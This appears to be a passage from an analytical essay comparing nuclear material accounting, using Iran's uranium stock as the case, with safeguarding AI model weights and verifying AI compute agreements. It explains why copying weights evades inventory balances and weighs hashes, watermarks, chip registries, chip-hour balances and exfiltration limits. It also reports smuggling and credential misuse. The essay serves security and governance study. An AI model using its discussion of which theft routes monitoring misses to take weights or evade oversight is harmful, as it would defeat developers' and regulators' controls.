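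Environmental samples provided separate evidence of undeclared material. At Varamin, which the IAEA believes was a secret pilot plant, inspectors found particles of processed uranium. At Turquzabad, a warehouse area in Tehran, they found particles of low-enriched uranium containing uranium-236, an isotope that forms when uranium-235 captures a neutron in a reactor. The work at Varamin could not explain those particles. The IAEA also believes trucks removed some containers from Turquzabad intact in 2018, and it does not know where they went.

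Iran denies any nuclear activity at either place and suspects that saboteurs planted the particles. Sabotage could explain particles in a warehouse, but not a shortage in Iran's own waste figures. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Varamin, Turquzabad and Lavisan-Shian (The Jakarta Post, *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*, 2025). On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

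### The stock that inspectors can no longer see

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had stopped inspections and withdrawn its staff from Iran. The table gives the IAEA's estimate of Iran's uranium hexafluoride on 13 June, from *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The last column is calculated from the upper limit of each enrichment range.

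| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| 60% | 440.9 | 265 |

Iran had another 834.4 kg of enriched uranium in other chemical forms. The stock at 60 percent contained more than ten significant quantities, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The IAEA estimated the remaining 8 kg from information from Iran and the plants' past operating records. The opening figure was therefore good accounting.

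Nobody outside Iran has been able to check it since. IAEA chief Rafael Grossi told reporters in March 2026 that a little over 200 kg of the 60 percent material had been at Isfahan at the last inspection. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that he thought the stock was still mainly there and that the attacks might have destroyed some held elsewhere. In February the agency had seen regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored the material, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

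Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites after Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium* lists the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other facilities in the capital. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for information on Iran's uranium stockpile. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency once more stopped its inspections. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June.

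The agency's next full account, dated 13 November 2026, repeated the figure of 440.9 kg because the agency had no newer data. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* adds that the location of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was also unknown. Inspectors had visited Bushehr twice in the previous three months but had received no information on the status of Iran's other declared plants. The IAEA wrote that it could not rule out diversion. By then 17 months had passed since the first attacks, while the agency's older guideline was to detect a diversion of material like the 440.9 kg within one month.

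One of the plants, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, has never been inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due the next day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

At the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it had condemned the attacks (JNS, *Iran*). Iran had already told the agency that normal safeguards were legally untenable and impracticable under attack. The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented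 but says that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. Iran understandably fears that naming a storage site would invite another strike, but a state that had diverted the material could give the same reason for keeping its location secret.

### What a new inventory could settle

If Iran readmitted inspectors and showed them the original cylinders, measurement would be the easy part. A 1 percent error in measuring the stock enriched to 60 percent would be less than 3 kg of uranium-235, about a tenth of a significant quantity. Inspectors could weigh the cylinders, measure the enrichment, compare identity numbers and examine any surviving seals. If everything matched the old records, they could be fairly confident that nobody had diverted the declared stock.

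Inspectors would be less confident that the stock was intact if the uranium had been moved into new containers, because Iran could in principle have replaced some of it with material from an undeclared source. Replacing one significant quantity would take about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which would require roughly 6 tonnes of natural uranium if the waste stream contained 0.3 percent uranium-235. Unlike declared low enriched uranium, undeclared ore could be used without leaving a deficit elsewhere in the accounts. Iran would also need a working enrichment plant, and the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the ones that inspectors knew about. Substitution therefore seems unlikely, but inspectors could not rule it out without knowing more about the Isfahan plant and Iran's centrifuges. They could compare the minor isotopes and impurities in the material in the new containers with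 those in their old samples.

A shortage would be harder to interpret. Suppose inspectors found 340.9 kg and Iran attributed the other 100 kg to the bombing. If Iran had calculated the 100 kg by subtracting the amount found from the earlier total, the figure would not be evidence that the bombing caused the loss. Inspectors would need evidence from the damaged buildings, such as ruptured cylinders with identification numbers that match the records and uranium deposits in the rubble.

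Even an actual measurement of the rubble could miss a large theft. Debris from a bombed plant would probably be harder to measure than ordinary stored waste, for which the expected uncertainty is 25 percent. Even at 25 percent, the error on 100 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent would be 15 kg of uranium-235. By the 3.29σ rule, a diversion would have to reach about 49 kg of uranium-235, nearly two significant quantities, before inspectors had a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

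Inspectors could use whatever they found as the opening inventory for new accounts and reinstall seals and cameras. Later removals from that stock would again show up as deficits. They could not tell from the count when any missing uranium had left, or whether Iran had made more elsewhere during the months without inspections. To find out whether it had made more, they would need access to undeclared locations and to records of ore and centrifuge production. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material until Iran implements the Additional Protocol, which it stopped applying in February 2021.

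## Why copying model weights leaves no deficit

If inspectors returned to Iran and measured whatever uranium was left, they could open a new account, and anyone who later took some would reduce the stock. An AI developer could not detect theft by keeping the same kind of account for its model weights, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the developer with as many copies as before.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a model's weights as the result of a very resource-intensive training process. Anyone who obtains the weights can retrain the model for a new purpose, or run it as it is on enough suitable computers. The weights take up little space. The largest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta introduced in 2023, has about 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

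### The balance for a store of files

Suppose a developer treats its secure storage as a material balance area and counts copies of one model instead of kilograms. It begins the quarter with three authorised copies, receives one and sends one to another data centre. Staff delete the local copy after sending it, so the file moves much as a can of plutonium would. The table compares an ordinary quarter with one in which an insider also copies a file onto a private drive and takes the drive home.

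| Copies of the model | Ordinary quarter | Quarter with a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 3 | 3 |
| Received | 1 | 1 |
| Sent out | 1 | 1 |
| Book inventory | 3 | 3 |
| Ending count | 3 | 3 |
| **MUF** | **0** | **0** |

The insider's copy does not appear in any of the four terms. It did not exist at the beginning, nobody received it or recorded sending it, and it was gone by the time of the count. Stolen plutonium, by contrast, was part of the stock, so the final count comes up short.

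For files, the conservation equation behind the balance needs two more terms:

ending inventory − beginning inventory = inputs − outputs + copies made − copies deleted

The theft adds one to the copies made and one to the outputs, and the two cancel. At the plutonium fuel plant, an unrecorded delivery of 8 kg could hide a theft of 8 kg in the same way, but the diverter would first have to find another 8 kg of plutonium. With a file, the act of copying creates the extra copy that offsets the theft.

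An accountant could add a ledger entry for copies made, much as a reactor's ledger has one for new plutonium. But a reactor operator can calculate the new plutonium from the heat the reactor produces, whereas a file's contents don't show how many times someone has copied it. The entry would therefore cover only the copies that staff chose to report. It could still explain discrepancies in honest bookkeeping. If staff sent a copy to the other data centre and forgot to delete their own, they would count four files against a book inventory of three, and the entry would account for the extra file.

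### What a test of this balance can detect

Counts of files can go wrong. A server may be offline on the day, or staff may list one backup twice, so MUF will sometimes be 1 or −1 when nobody has stolen anything. Let M be the result of the balance, including such mistakes. As long as the insider's copying does not affect the ledger, the authorised files or the way staff count them, the following holds for every value m:

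**P(M = m, given a theft) = P(M = m, given no theft)**

A test is a rule that raises an alarm for certain values of M. The chance of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities of those values, and the sum is the same with and without a theft:

**P(alarm, given a theft) = P(alarm, given no theft) = the false-alarm rate**

This holds wherever the accountant sets the threshold and however many copies the insider makes. More frequent counts do not help, because the series of results has the same distribution whether or not the insider copies the weights. Page's test, which adds up small signs of a loss over many balances, would not help either, because copying leaves no such signs. If staff counted without error, M would always be zero, and a test that sounded an alarm for any other value would produce no false alarms but would also miss every theft by copying.

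The result differs from Miller's for a yearly balance at Rokkasho, though the two may look similar. Inspectors at Rokkasho could improve their chances of detecting a loss by measuring better, as the table shows for tests with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| Measurement or counting error | Chance of detecting 8 kg missing at Rokkasho | Chance of detecting a copied file |
|---|---|---|
| At the level Miller assumed | 6.2% | 5% |
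| Half as large | 7.6% | 5% |
| A tenth as large | 28% | 5% |
| 31 times smaller | 95% | 5% |

Better measurement makes the 8 kg shift in Rokkasho's material balance easier to detect, but it can't help detect a copied file, because copying leaves the balance unchanged. Taking more plutonium also raises a thief's risk of detection, whereas an insider who copies a file a thousand times is no more likely to be caught by the balance than one who copies it once.

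Finding every authorised copy of a model's weights in place is therefore no evidence against theft. Suppose a plant manager believes there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody took 8 kg from the plutonium fuel plant this year. If the yearly test raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, because the test would almost certainly have caught such a loss. A developer who starts with the same suspicion about its weights and finds every authorised copy in place should still put the chance at 1 in 100.

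Several writers on AI treaties have noticed that nuclear methods do not carry over easily. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and they see no equivalent for AI. Help Net Security's article about their paper, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, puts it more bluntly: "Software leaves nothing to weigh or count". That is fair for predicting how a military model will behave, which is the paper's main concern, but less accurate for theft. A developer can count its files and measure them to the last byte, but copying them changes neither the number of files nor their size.

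*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment but finds no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation to the release of a model's weights. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, likewise applies the accounting analogy to AI chips, which are physical objects, rather than to the models that run on them.

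### Why copies do not add up like kilograms

A balance also needs amounts that add, and the IAEA's significant quantity depends on the danger growing with the total as well. A thief who takes 4 kg of plutonium twice has 8 kg, enough for the IAEA to consider a bomb possible. Copies of model weights can be counted and added too, but stealing the same weights again lets the thief do nothing that the first copy did not already allow. Running the model for more users takes more computers, but the thief can make any extra copies without stealing them.

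Counting bytes would not show a deficit either. An insider who copied 1.3 GB a day would need 100 days to collect LLaMA's 130 GB, which resembles a protracted diversion, but the store would still contain all 130 GB at the end and the balance would be zero. Bytes are also a poor measure of how close the thief is to success, because half the weights of one model will not work with half the weights of an unrelated one, whereas a diverter can combine 4 kg of plutonium from one plant with 4 kg from another.

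Half of a model's weight file may be of little use to a thief. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, so someone with only the first half of the layers would get a long list of intermediate numbers instead of an answer. This gives the developer some protection if a theft is interrupted, but there is no fixed fraction at which a partial copy becomes dangerous. The danger depends on which weights are missing, how well the thief can repair the gaps by retraining, and what the complete model could do. The IAEA can use 8 kg as its threshold for plutonium from almost any reactor, but 130 GB of weights might be an outdated model or part of a very capable one.

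### Altered copies and deleted ones

Uranium remains uranium when somebody dissolves it or converts it to another compound, so inspectors can follow it through a plant. Model weights are easier to disguise because engineers usually identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one bit of a 130 GB file produces a completely different fingerprint.

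A thief can change a file's hash, the fingerprint used to identify it, without trying to disguise the file. People often compress models by rounding the weights so that they run on cheaper computers. Rounding LLaMA's weights from 16 bits to 4 would shrink 130 GB to about 33 GB, usually with some loss of quality, and a search for the original hash would miss the compressed file. Retraining also changes the hash. Özcan and colleagues write that people with access to the weights can alter a model's behaviour with minimal cost and effort.

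Such altered versions circulate widely. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a members-only site where people preserve publicly released models by sharing copies. On 30 November 2026, 23 of the 33 entries in the site's public catalogue were models that somebody had modified to stop them refusing requests.

An accountant tracking model weights would need a rule for what counts as a copy. A compressed version with nearly all of the original's abilities should presumably count, but a model retrained heavily enough becomes a different one. Nuclear accountants do not have this difficulty, because a gram of plutonium counts the same in powder or in solution. Investigators who suspect that one model comes from another can compare the two models' weights or answers, and often find a close resemblance. But they first have to obtain the suspect model, or at least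 use it.

A competitor can also gain some of a model's value without taking its weights, by putting many questions to the model and training another one on the answers. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to extract the capabilities of its Claude model in this way. If the accusation is right, even a perfect list of every copy of Claude's weights would not have revealed the extraction.

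Deletion is hard to verify for a related reason. A state that gives back 8 kg of plutonium no longer has that 8 kg, and inspectors can weigh what they receive. Someone who hands over a drive with stolen weights may have kept another copy, and inspectors can't tell by examining the drive. They also can't tell from an empty drive whether its owner deleted the only copy.

A verifier can do somewhat better for a single device by filling its memory with random data. If a device can hold 200 GB and returns 200 GB of random data exactly as sent, it had no room left for the weights. This works only if the verifier knows the device's true capacity and can stop it from getting help from another computer. It also can't detect a copy stored elsewhere, such as on a drive in somebody's desk. Özcan and colleagues describe openly released weights as having "no undo button", and the same is true of stolen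 weights once the thief has passed them on.

### Hashes and lists of authorised copies

Developers have good reason to hash their weights, because hashes can reveal tampering. On 1 December 2026, the file sizes and hashes of all 33 entries in the catalogue that *LibreAGI* describes matched the originals on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open models, so members could check that a download was unaltered. But every perfect copy has the same hash, so a match doesn't show how many copies exist.

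An intact seal on a can of plutonium is evidence that the plutonium is still inside, but a matching hash doesn't show whether model weights have been stolen. It is evidence that nobody has altered the file, and a thief can read and copy the file without altering it.

More advanced methods have the same limit. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) describes how a company could attach the hash of its weights to each use of a model. It also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company show, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. Customers could use either method to avoid imitations, but neither would expose a stolen copy, which would have the right hash and could produce valid proofs.

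Another reply is to keep a register of every authorised copy. This is a book inventory, but counting what is in the store cannot reveal unauthorised copies. A count can reveal that nuclear material has been taken because the store then holds less than the books record. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would have to search everywhere outside the store to show that the register is incomplete.

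The site in *LibreAGI* has a register of this kind, since it gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model with only one copy. The site can count the copies that members offer to one another, but not those people keep on disconnected drives.

A log of who opened or moved a file is more useful against theft, because it records the copying itself rather than a change in the stock. Google's security systems detected an employee's suspicious activity in this way, according to *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*, a San Jose Inside report on a February 2026 indictment. Prosecutors allege that the engineer had sent hundreds of files, including processor secrets, to an outside messaging platform. Google cut off her access in August 2023. She and her husband then allegedly spent months photographing hundreds of computer screens showing confidential documents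 from Google and his employer.

Someone can copy data by photographing a screen, which involves no file transfer that a log could record. This would hardly work for model weights, since LLaMA would take 13 million photographs at 5,000 numbers per screen. But it illustrates that logs, like guards and cameras, cover only the routes that somebody thought to monitor.

### Watermarks and quantum states

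A developer can also hide a watermark in a model, such as a pattern in the weights or an unusual answer to a secret question. If each customer's version has a different mark, the mark in a leaked copy can show whose version was copied. The French company Mistral had some success with this in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of one of the company's older models.

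But people could examine Miqu because somebody had posted it on a public website. A spy agency that ran stolen weights on its own computers would give the developer nothing to examine. Watermarks therefore help prove where a known copy came from, as the isotopes in the particles at Dimona reportedly did for uranium, but they help much less with detecting a theft. A thief may also weaken the watermark by retraining the model.

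Quantum physics seems to offer a stronger remedy, because it forbids the copying of an unknown quantum state. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek proved this in 1982, as did Dennis Dieks independently. The proof is short. Physicists describe how alike two states are by a number called their overlap, s. It is 1 if the states are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. As long as nobody measures a system, quantum mechanics keeps the overlap between its possible states constant. A machine that copied both states perfectly would turn each into a pair, and the overlap of two pairs is s × s. So:

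**s = s²**

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. If two states have an overlap of 0.7, copying them would have to reduce the overlap to 0.49, which the laws of quantum mechanics do not allow. A secret held in states like these would be a little like plutonium, in that a thief could not take it and leave the original intact.

The same equation shows why the theorem does not protect weights. A computer must reliably tell a stored 0 from a stored 1, so the overlap between them is practically zero, and the theorem permits copying. A developer could in principle encode the weights in quantum states after training, but today's AI chips run on ordinary data, so anyone running the model would have to convert the weights back first, and an insider could copy them then. The developer would also have to be sure that nobody had kept an ordinary copy from training.

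### Leaks of weights and of other secrets

Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 without any of Meta's files going missing. The company announced the model that February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link, which let anyone download the files in pieces from other users' computers. Meta then tried to have copies taken off websites, but it could not delete the ones people had already saved.

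If Meta had counted its files that week, none would have been missing. Every researcher it had approved, including anyone responsible for the leak, could also have shown an intact copy. Meta learned of the leak because the files appeared in public. Recovering the plutonium from Tokai's glove boxes closed most of the gap there, but finding a copy of LLaMA on someone's laptop did not reduce the number of copies elsewhere.

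The better-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly involve secrets other than model weights. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software Google uses to train and run large models. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Sentenced For ‘Economic Espionage’ On Sharing AI Trade Secrets* dates the thefts to between May 2022 and April 2023. An inventory of Google's documents would have found nothing missing at any point from the first theft to Ding's resignation in December 2023.

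Two incidents at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 also involved no theft of weights. In March, according to the OECD entry, the company accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, members of a private online group gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because it could help with dangerous cyberattacks.

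The group in the Mythos incident seems only to have used the model, although Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) calls the incident a leak in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they got in with the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, then used the model to build simple websites. Anthropic had found no sign that they had reached beyond the contractor's environment. They benefited from the model without copying it, which is another reason a count of copies would have missed the intrusion.

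None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading company's closed weights. That is only mildly encouraging, because developers can't expect to notice such a theft. A thief who wanted to use the weights quietly would have no reason to post them on 4chan, and copying them would leave the originals in place.

Developers therefore must work harder to prevent the first copy. Таралеж's *Anthropic повече от месец е спряла обучението на нов модел*, a Bulgarian article based on Reuters reporting, reports that Anthropic suspended the initial training of a new top-tier model for more than a month to better protect model weights and other intellectual property from theft. Anthropic disclosed the pause in its stock market listing documents.

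Governments that wanted to monitor every use of a model would face the same problem on a larger scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights at a few sites, such as the data centre that trained the model and a small number of others. Another party would have to be able to verify that security at those sites protected the weights from insiders. The paper warns that protecting weights from the most capable states could take many years, and a single copy made before then could allow the model to be used without monitoring.

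## What around the weights can be counted

Counting files cannot reveal that somebody has copied them, but a thief who wants to use a large model also needs things that are harder to copy. Running the model takes chips, and training a new one takes many chips for a long time. The thief has to get a very large file out of the building and, if the developer has encrypted it, needs a key to read it. Counting chips and the hours they run is mainly useful for checking promises about AI training, while metering outgoing data and counting keys help guard the weights themselves.

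### Registering chips

AI chips are items in the nuclear accountant's sense. Each has a serial number, and a chip that leaves a building is no longer in it. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 9,000 chips, receives 1,200 and sends 200 broken ones back to the manufacturer. Its book inventory is 10,000. If inspectors find 9,992, eight chips are missing, as many as a typical AI server holds. The operator might claim that a server failed and went to scrap, so inspectors would have to see broken chips before anyone destroyed them.

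Smugglers have already tested such counts. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to evade the restrictions. According to the Associated Press's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China.

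EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw nonworking dummies and that the real equipment was already gone. They also cite a recording from that December, just before a US Commerce Department inspection, in which a contractor and others use a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Fortune (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly used the same dummies to pass more than one inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, later pleaded guilty to four counts. A co-founder of Super Micro pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large.

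If the allegations are right, the count failed because the auditors identified servers by their labels. Nuclear inspectors expose dummies by measuring something that is hard to imitate, such as neutrons. The equivalent for a chip is a calculation, so inspectors could switch on randomly chosen servers and run a test calculation. If all 2,107 servers were dummies, testing one would be enough. If only 100 were, testing 48 would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, by the sampling formula used for nuclear containers.

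Other smugglers try to keep chips out of the records altogether. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes a case in which shipping papers listed Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips as goods such as adapter cards. A registry that started at the data centre would never include those chips. If it started at the factory, it would show a shipment from the manufacturer with no matching receipt at an approved site, which is a shipper/receiver difference. It would still omit chips sold before the registry existed and chips from undeclared factories.

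A perfect registry would also not show who is using the chips. A company can rent computing power abroad without importing hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for suspected chip diversion, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes him and reports that a research group linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that US authorities have announced no charges. If Huang's count was right, it is good evidence that the chips had not gone to China by then, but it does not show whether Chinese customers were using them remotely.

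### Balancing chip-hours

An accountant can count chip-hours to learn how much work the chips have done. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The operator can use each chip-hour only once, so time used to train a secret model is not available for customers. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month.

| One month at the data centre | Chip-hours |
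|---|---|
| Available (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Logged as declared work | 6,900,000 |
| Recorded as idle | 200,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **100,000** |

The unexplained time equals ten hours' work by the whole data centre, or a month's work by about 139 chips. Crashed jobs, gaps in the logs or undeclared training might account for it.

The balance is useful only if idle time is measured separately from the job logs. If an operator records all time missing from the logs as idle, the remainder will always be zero, as it is when nuclear waste is estimated by difference. Electricity use provides a check. If a busy chip draws 0.6 kilowatts more than an idle one, 100,000 chip-hours of secret work disguised as idle time would add 60 megawatt-hours to the month's consumption. That is only about 1.4 percent of the extra electricity that the declared work uses, so the meters would have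 to be accurate.

Inspectors also have to collect this evidence as the work happens. Staff could still weigh the plutonium in Tokai's glove boxes years later, but computing leaves no material to measure afterwards. If the logs for March are unreliable, nobody can measure that month's computing again in June.

Whether 100,000 chip-hours matters depends on what the parties have agreed. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ calculations and each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second:

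10²⁵ / (400 trillion × 3,600 seconds) = 6.9 million chip-hours

A run at the limit would use nearly all the data centre's chip-hours for a month, about seventy times the unexplained amount. If the records have a standard deviation of 1 percent, or 72,000 chip-hours, the 3.29σ rule gives a 95 percent chance of detecting 237,000 missing chip-hours. Measurement errors therefore could not conceal a run at the limit in a single data centre of this size.

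A hundred sites might be able to hide the run together. If a state divided it equally, each site would have to hide only 69,000 chip-hours, less than one standard deviation. Inspectors could add up the balances, as they do to detect a protracted diversion of plutonium. If the sites' errors were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 720,000 chip-hours, and the missing 6.9 million would be obvious. But if every site used the same faulty logging software, the standard deviation would be 7.2 million, and a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect the run only about a quarter of the time.

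A state could also log a forbidden training run as ordinary customer work. The hours would then balance, just as a nuclear ledger does when an operator falsifies an entry. To catch this, inspectors would have to check what the chips computed, perhaps by rerunning a random sample of jobs. If 1 percent of the jobs were falsely logged, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

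Even accurately reported chip-hours are an imperfect measure of danger. Daley points out that better algorithms could let a developer produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent while staying below it. Some models also gain abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer a question. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also depends on design skill, but physics sets a minimum, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for chips.

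A chip-hour balance would miss the theft of weights almost completely. Copying a file takes storage and network capacity but hardly any time on an AI chip. Running the stolen model uses chip-hours, but these would appear in the thief's records, if there are any, rather than the owner's.

### Metering what leaves the building

A meter on the network connection measures the copy as it leaves, so it does not depend on a deficit in the stock. This is practical because large models take up so much data. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long it would take to send the model at various speeds, both at full size and compressed to a quarter of that size.

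| Outgoing data rate | Full model (2 TB) | Compressed model (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

A developer that limits how fast data can leave has more time to notice a theft of the weights before it is complete. Early detection matters more for weights than for plutonium, because the owner of stolen plutonium can at least hope to recover it.

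The limit cannot be lower than the service needs, however. Suppose 10,000 customers are reading answers at once and each receives 200 bytes of text a second. That adds up to 16 megabits a second, enough to carry the whole 2 terabytes in under 12 days. A balance can tighten this considerably:

**unexplained data = data sent − data in recorded answers and other approved transfers**

If the developer can match 99 percent of the traffic to recorded answers, sending the model through the remaining 1 percent would take more than three years. Moving the weights to another data centre would exceed any such limit, so these transfers need a separate channel and their own approval, much like shipments of nuclear material.

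Unlike a material balance, a meter covers only one route out. It would not register a storage drive in an employee's pocket, so a developer also has to control which devices people can connect and what they carry out. It also cannot distinguish an ordinary customer from a competitor collecting answers to train another model, because the answers sent to both are recorded and the totals match.

### Keeping the key in hardware

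Encryption makes the weights useless to anyone without the key. If the key exists only inside devices built never to release it, a thief needs a device as well as the file. Item accounting then works again, because the devices are physical objects that staff can count. Suppose a developer has 40 devices that can unlock a model, adds 10 and destroys 2. The records show 48. If staff find 47, somebody has lost or taken one.

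This depends on the decrypted weights staying inside the protected hardware while the model runs. A large model may be spread over many chips, and the protection then has to cover all of them and the connections between them. If the decrypted weights exist anywhere else, an insider can copy them from there, and the count of devices will still be 48.

The key also has to stay in the device. A common key length is 256 bits, short enough to write on a slip of paper. A limit of 1 megabit a second would delay such a key by less than a thousandth of a second. Metering, which helps protect the weights because they are large, therefore can't protect the key. A developer that keeps a spare key for emergencies needs to guard it at least as well as the devices.

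A count of the devices also cannot reveal misuse by an authorized user. The group that used a contractor's credentials to get into Anthropic's Mythos did not need the weights file or the key.

### What existed by late 2026

Of these four methods, registering and tracking chips had come closest to satisfying an outside inspector. In 2025 Nvidia introduced a monitoring program, later named Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers and which sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. On 30 November 2026 the company made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that, by Nvidia's count, the program covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery.

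For Nvidia's two newest chip generations, the program includes cryptographic attestation, which confirms that the hardware is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. Moving a sticker would not defeat this check. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists only basic compatibility for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 chips named in the Super Micro indictment. It also notes that the number of chips covered does not measure how well the program prevents diversion. Attestation identifies a chip but does not by itself keep a model key inside it.

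The program estimates a chip's location partly from network delay. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second is at most 300 km away. A slow connection can only make the chip seem farther away.

An accountant could use some of the same readings for a chip-hour balance. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs) reports that the program's early version already recorded how heavily customers used each chip. Nvidia offered these usage records to operators for managing their own equipment, while it now promises US auditors evidence of the chips' identity and location. A balance of chip-hours between rival states remains a proposal.

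Developers had begun to use the protections for weights inside their own companies. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Since the H100, Nvidia has offered "confidential computing", which protects data and models while a chip works on them. Companies run these security measures for themselves, and a foreign inspector would have to take the company's word for the results.

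The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to reveal diversion. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easier to believe. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed it.

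The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, and the March version includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise people can move things before the auditors arrive. The Super Micro case supports this, since the alleged relabelling took place the night before an inspection.

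### The debate over an "IAEA for AI"

A country can use its own law to track its exports, but an agreement between rival states needs an inspector both sides accept. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, both proposed an international agency for AI like the IAEA. That year Baker made an early case for verifying AI agreements through chips. He considered only training on very large numbers of specialised chips, and concluded that with enough preparation the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed.

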